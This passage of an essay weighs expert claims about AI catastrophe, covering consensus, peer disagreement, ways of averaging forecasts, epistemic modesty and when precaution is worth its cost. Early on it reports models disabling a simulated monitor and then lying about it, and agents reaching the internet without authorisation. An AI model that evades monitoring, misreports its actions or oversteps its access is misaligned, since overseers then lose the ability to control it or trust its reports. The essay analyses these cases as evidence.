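| AI will probably cause a catastrophe | none | theory, forecasts, extrapolation from experiments |

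The first claim does best on Miller's second condition. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In a very different experiment, researchers trained an AI agent in a game where a coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent was competent, but it had learned the wrong goal. Neither experiment shows how a much more capable system would behave.

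The second claim has support from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate body that the UN General Assembly created in 2025 to document both consensus and disagreement. The panel's 40 members describe keeping AI agents controllable as an unsolved problem in their *Preliminary Report* (July 2026). The panel presents its findings as "a broad consensus among its members", although no member has to endorse every point. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could agree with that statement, which probably helps explain why such a varied panel could agree on something similar.

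The third claim fails before Miller's conditions apply, because there is no consensus to explain. Parts of the argument for it also depend on a narrow range of evidence. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published a paper arguing that AI systems able to do AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they cited figures from Anthropic, where the share of research and development done by AI with only light human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August. A paper with figures gives critics much more to examine than a one-sentence statement does, but researchers would need comparable data from other companies to know whether the trend is general.

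Social diversity is harder to judge. The UN panel's members come from every region, and the advisers to the International AI Safety Report included both Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI is a normal technology rather than a looming superintelligence. But Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other, and at least two more people, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, served on both, so it would be a mistake to count the two reports as independent confirmation.

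The UN has also acknowledged conflicts of interest on its panel. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close links to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing. The comparison with Miller's tobacco companies is imperfect because it isn't obvious which conclusion these donors would prefer. A panel without such links would still be better evidence.

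Both reports will also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that AI systems could not yet operate on their own for long enough to escape control. Since then, according to Stan, about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents have reached the internet without authorisation during the Hugging Face incident. That was not a permanent loss of control, but a reader who defers to an expert review should check what has happened since its evidence cutoff.

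### What "broad scientific consensus" would require

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". It doesn't define how broad the consensus must be or who counts as a scientist. It also requires agreement about a future project, which is harder to obtain than agreement that a particular method has passed its tests.

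One possible standard is that 90% of researchers put the chance of disaster below 10%. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 49% and 62% of respondents did so, depending on the question. Reaching 90% would require many worried researchers to change their minds. Even then, a 10% risk of disaster would be far too high for most people. With a limit of 1% or 0.1%, the field would be even further from agreement.

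A survey could also meet the standard for bad reasons, for example if worried researchers left the field or companies hired most of the people eligible to answer. Miller's conditions suggest a stricter test. Researchers would first have to agree on what "controllable" means and which experiments would show that a system isn't. Several independent groups would then have to get good results by different methods, and people with no financial interest in the project would have to find those results convincing. An organiser could publish the list of researchers, the questions and the required majority in advance so that nobody could adjust the test later.

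Some evidence would still be missing, because nobody could test a superintelligence before building one. Researchers would have to extrapolate from weaker systems, and they might reasonably disagree about how far. Critics can object that the condition might never be met, which would make the prohibition permanent. Supporters can answer that they want a long prohibition if nobody can make a convincing case for safety. The requirement places the burden of proof on the builders, and whether it belongs there depends on both how likely a mistake is and how bad it would be.

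### When equally good judges disagree

Outsiders have no consensus to defer to on the probability of catastrophe. Philosophers have spent two decades discussing a simplified version of this problem, in which two "epistemic peers", people who have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it, reach different conclusions.

David Christensen's best-known example is a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out their share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. In *Epistemology of Disagreement: The Good News* (2007), he argues for the conciliatory view, that each should become much less confident and consider the two answers about equally likely. The view allows for exceptions, such as when one friend's answer is $450, which is more than the whole bill.

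Adam Elga defended a strict version, the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* the same year. Suppose a woman were entitled to favour her own answer whenever she and a peer disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, she could conclude that she had usually been right, and so was the better judge, without having checked any of the answers. Elga thought this was absurd and inferred that she was not entitled to favour her own answer in the first place.

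Thomas Kelly defended the steadfast view in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, while the other misreads it and says 80%. The equal weight view tells both to move to 50%, regardless of which one reasoned well. Kelly thinks the first person may stay close to 20%. He later accepted that a peer's opinion is some evidence, which a person should add to the original evidence. Conciliationists usually reply that neither person can tell from their own point of view which of them made the mistake.

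Conciliatory views also run into a problem when applied to themselves. Kelly is presumably Elga's peer in philosophy, so Elga's rule seems to require him to lose much of his confidence in it. In 2010 Elga accepted that a conciliatory rule cannot coherently apply to itself, and argued that it should include an exception for itself.

Kelly's view is little help to an outsider, who has no expert assessment of the evidence to hold on to. Elga's work is more useful. He noticed that in disputes about many connected questions, people seldom regard their opponents as peers. Yann LeCun and Hinton disagree about language models, engineering and the motives an AI system would have, so each has reasons to doubt the other's judgement. An outsider with no opinion on these questions lacks those reasons and has to find some way to use both men's opinions.

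### Averaging 1%, 5% and 50%

Suppose three equally qualified experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 50%. An outsider who weights them equally still has to choose how to combine the numbers, and that choice greatly affects the result.

| Method | 1%, 5%, 50% | If the highest is 90% | If the lowest is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 18.7% | 32% | 18.3% |
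| Geometric mean of the odds | 7.5% | 14.4% | 1.7% |

The last method converts each probability into odds, multiplies the three odds together and takes the cube root. Here the odds are 1/99, 1/19 and 1, so the combined odds are about 0.081, or a probability of 7.5%.

Each method fits a different explanation of why the experts disagree. If one of them has the right understanding of AI and the reader has no idea which, the mean is correct, because each number has a one in three chance of being the one to use. If the extreme answers may be careless, the median is safer, since a single wild answer can't move it far. The geometric mean suits experts who have weighed the same evidence with random errors. Changing one answer from 1% to 0.01% lowers the geometric mean substantially but hardly changes the mean.

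The experts may also know different things. Suppose all three started at 10%, and each then learned one separate fact that moved them to their present figures. The reader should then combine the facts instead of averaging the opinions. The facts have likelihood ratios of 1/11, 9/19 and 9, which together turn the original odds of 1 to 9 into a probability of about 4%, lower than two of the three experts' estimates.

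The same three opinions can therefore justify anything from 4% to 19%, even before anyone questions the experts' competence.

### How modest to be

In late 2017 two writers connected with effective altruism published opposite answers to how much weight people should give their own opinions. *In defence of epistemic modesty*, by the British doctor Gregory Lewis, recommends that people treat their own opinion as only one among those of equally competent people, and adopt the view that the relevant experts would hold on balance. A modest person can still form and discuss an opinion, because Lewis distinguishes what seems true to someone on their own reasoning from what they should believe after taking everyone else into account.

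Eliezer Yudkowsky had been warning about superintelligent AI for more than a decade when he published *Inadequate Equilibria*, in which he argues that whether to trust experts depends on what their institutions reward. It is hard to beat the stock market, because anyone who finds a wrongly priced share can make money by correcting the price. But officials at the Bank of Japan did not stand to get rich by choosing a better monetary policy. Yudkowsky had believed the bank was creating too little money, and he felt vindicated when it changed course in 2013 and the economy improved.

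In another of his examples, his partner had severe winter depression that ordinary light boxes did not relieve. He could find no study that had tried much more light, so he filled their home with more than a hundred bright bulbs, and she improved. This is only one case, and the improvement may have had another cause. But the experiment was cheap, and he could soon see whether it had worked.

A small calculation shows where Lewis and Yudkowsky differ. Suppose a well-read outsider answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and judges them independently of the experts.

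| Experts' accuracy | Chance that the experts are right when the outsider disagrees |
|---|---|
| 90% | 79% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 60% | 39% |

The outsider should defer in the first case and not in the last. Lewis's advice is therefore good for fields that work well, and Yudkowsky's for fields that don't. In practice this is difficult to apply, because outsiders have to judge both the field's accuracy and their own, and people who are overconfident about a subject will probably be overconfident about these judgements too. Lewis's rule protects against that mistake. Yudkowsky would answer that excessive modesty is also a mistake, and that people can improve their judgement by making bets and tracking the results.

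Yudkowsky's Japanese example is also less immodest than it looks, because he was siding with some professional economists against others. Outsiders who take a position on AI usually do the same by siding with Hinton or LeCun.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe deserve limited trust by Yudkowsky's own test, because nobody can earn a reward for correctly predicting extinction. But that doesn't make outsiders' judgments any more reliable, since they get no more feedback than the experts do. Someone who follows Lewis and defers to the surveys will put the probability of catastrophe at several per cent or somewhat more. That is much higher than the estimate of a reader who finds the idea ridiculous, and much lower than that of Yudkowsky, who thinks disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

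### Acting on a minority's concern

People often have to act before they know what to believe. Governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may act too late. Both expert reports call this the evidence dilemma. Whether to act depends on the size of the possible loss and the burden of the precaution, as well as on how likely the loss is.

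Suppose a disaster would cost $1,000 billion. A research programme costs $1 billion and has a one in ten chance of finding a way to prevent it. Halting the dangerous work costs $100 billion and has a one in two chance of preventing it. The expected saving from each measure is the probability of disaster times the chance that the measure works times $1,000 billion.

| Probability of disaster | Expected saving from research (cost: $1 billion) | Expected saving from a halt (cost: $100 billion) |
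|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 5% | $5 billion | $25 billion |
| 30% | $30 billion | $150 billion |

Suppose research is justified if the probability of an AI catastrophe is above 1%, but a halt to AI development is justified only if it is above 20%. Suppose also that a credible minority of experts puts the probability at 50%, everyone else puts it at zero, and a reader gives the minority a 10% chance of being right. The reader's own probability is then 5%, which is enough to justify the research but not the halt, even though the reader thinks the minority is probably wrong.

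Research can also help people decide whether to halt. Suppose a study could show for certain whether the minority was right. There would be a 90% chance of it showing that no halt was needed, and a 10% chance of it showing that a halt costing $100 billion would save $250 billion on average, a net gain of $150 billion. The study would therefore be worth up to $15 billion to a reader who would otherwise do nothing.

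These sums are invented, and nobody agrees on a price for human extinction. Any very large figure would make the halt worthwhile at a much lower probability. But a halt might also be much more expensive than in the example, since it would delay medicines and other benefits, and less effective if some countries ignored it. The same experts' signatures can therefore give good support to a request for research but weak support to a prohibition.

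### Whether any frightening claim would qualify

One objection is that this reasoning can justify almost anything, because for any probability above zero, somebody can describe a disaster large enough for the expected loss to outweigh the burden of a precaution. Yudkowsky named the problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned it into a story. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him many times its value the next day. Each time Pascal doubts him, the mugger promises more. If Pascal simply multiplies probabilities by payoffs, he will eventually hand over his wallet, even though the mugger has given him no reason to believe the promises.

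One reply is that we should assign lower probabilities to larger claims. Anyone can add zeros to a promise, so the extra zeros are not evidence that it is true. If a promise that is ten times larger is also at least ten times less likely to be true, its expected value is no higher. This seems right about muggers, but it is less clear how it applies to AI. Extinction would be worse than a financial crisis, but we can't tell from that difference alone how much less likely it is.

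Another reply is that baseless claims tend to cancel out. A stranger who predicts disaster unless people stop using red ink is no more believable than one who predicts disaster if they do stop. A claim deserves action only if there is more reason to believe it than its opposite. The case for a precaution against AI therefore depends on the dangers of the precaution as well as the risk of extinction. A halt in one country, for example, might give the lead to less careful developers elsewhere.

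Defenders of the AI warnings also point out that their case doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Fewer than one American home in 300 has a reported fire in a typical year, yet most owners buy insurance. A 5% chance of catastrophe would be about fifteen times as high. Sceptics can reasonably reply that fire statistics come from millions of houses, whereas the 5% comes from people's opinions. But that is an argument for a lower probability, which the sceptics would have to support with evidence about AI, and not an argument against taking precautions if the danger really is 5% likely.

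The objection is strongest when the precaution can do serious harm. During India's state of emergency in the mid-1970s, when fear of overpopulation was at its height, officials sterilised more than six million men in a single year, many of them under pressure. Few of them could reverse the operation when the famine forecasts turned out to be wrong. By contrast, the biologists who stopped some of their own experiments in 1974 could start again the following year. A frightening claim with modest support is a much better reason for a pause like theirs than for mass sterilisation, especially if the people who propose the pause say in advance what evidence would end it.
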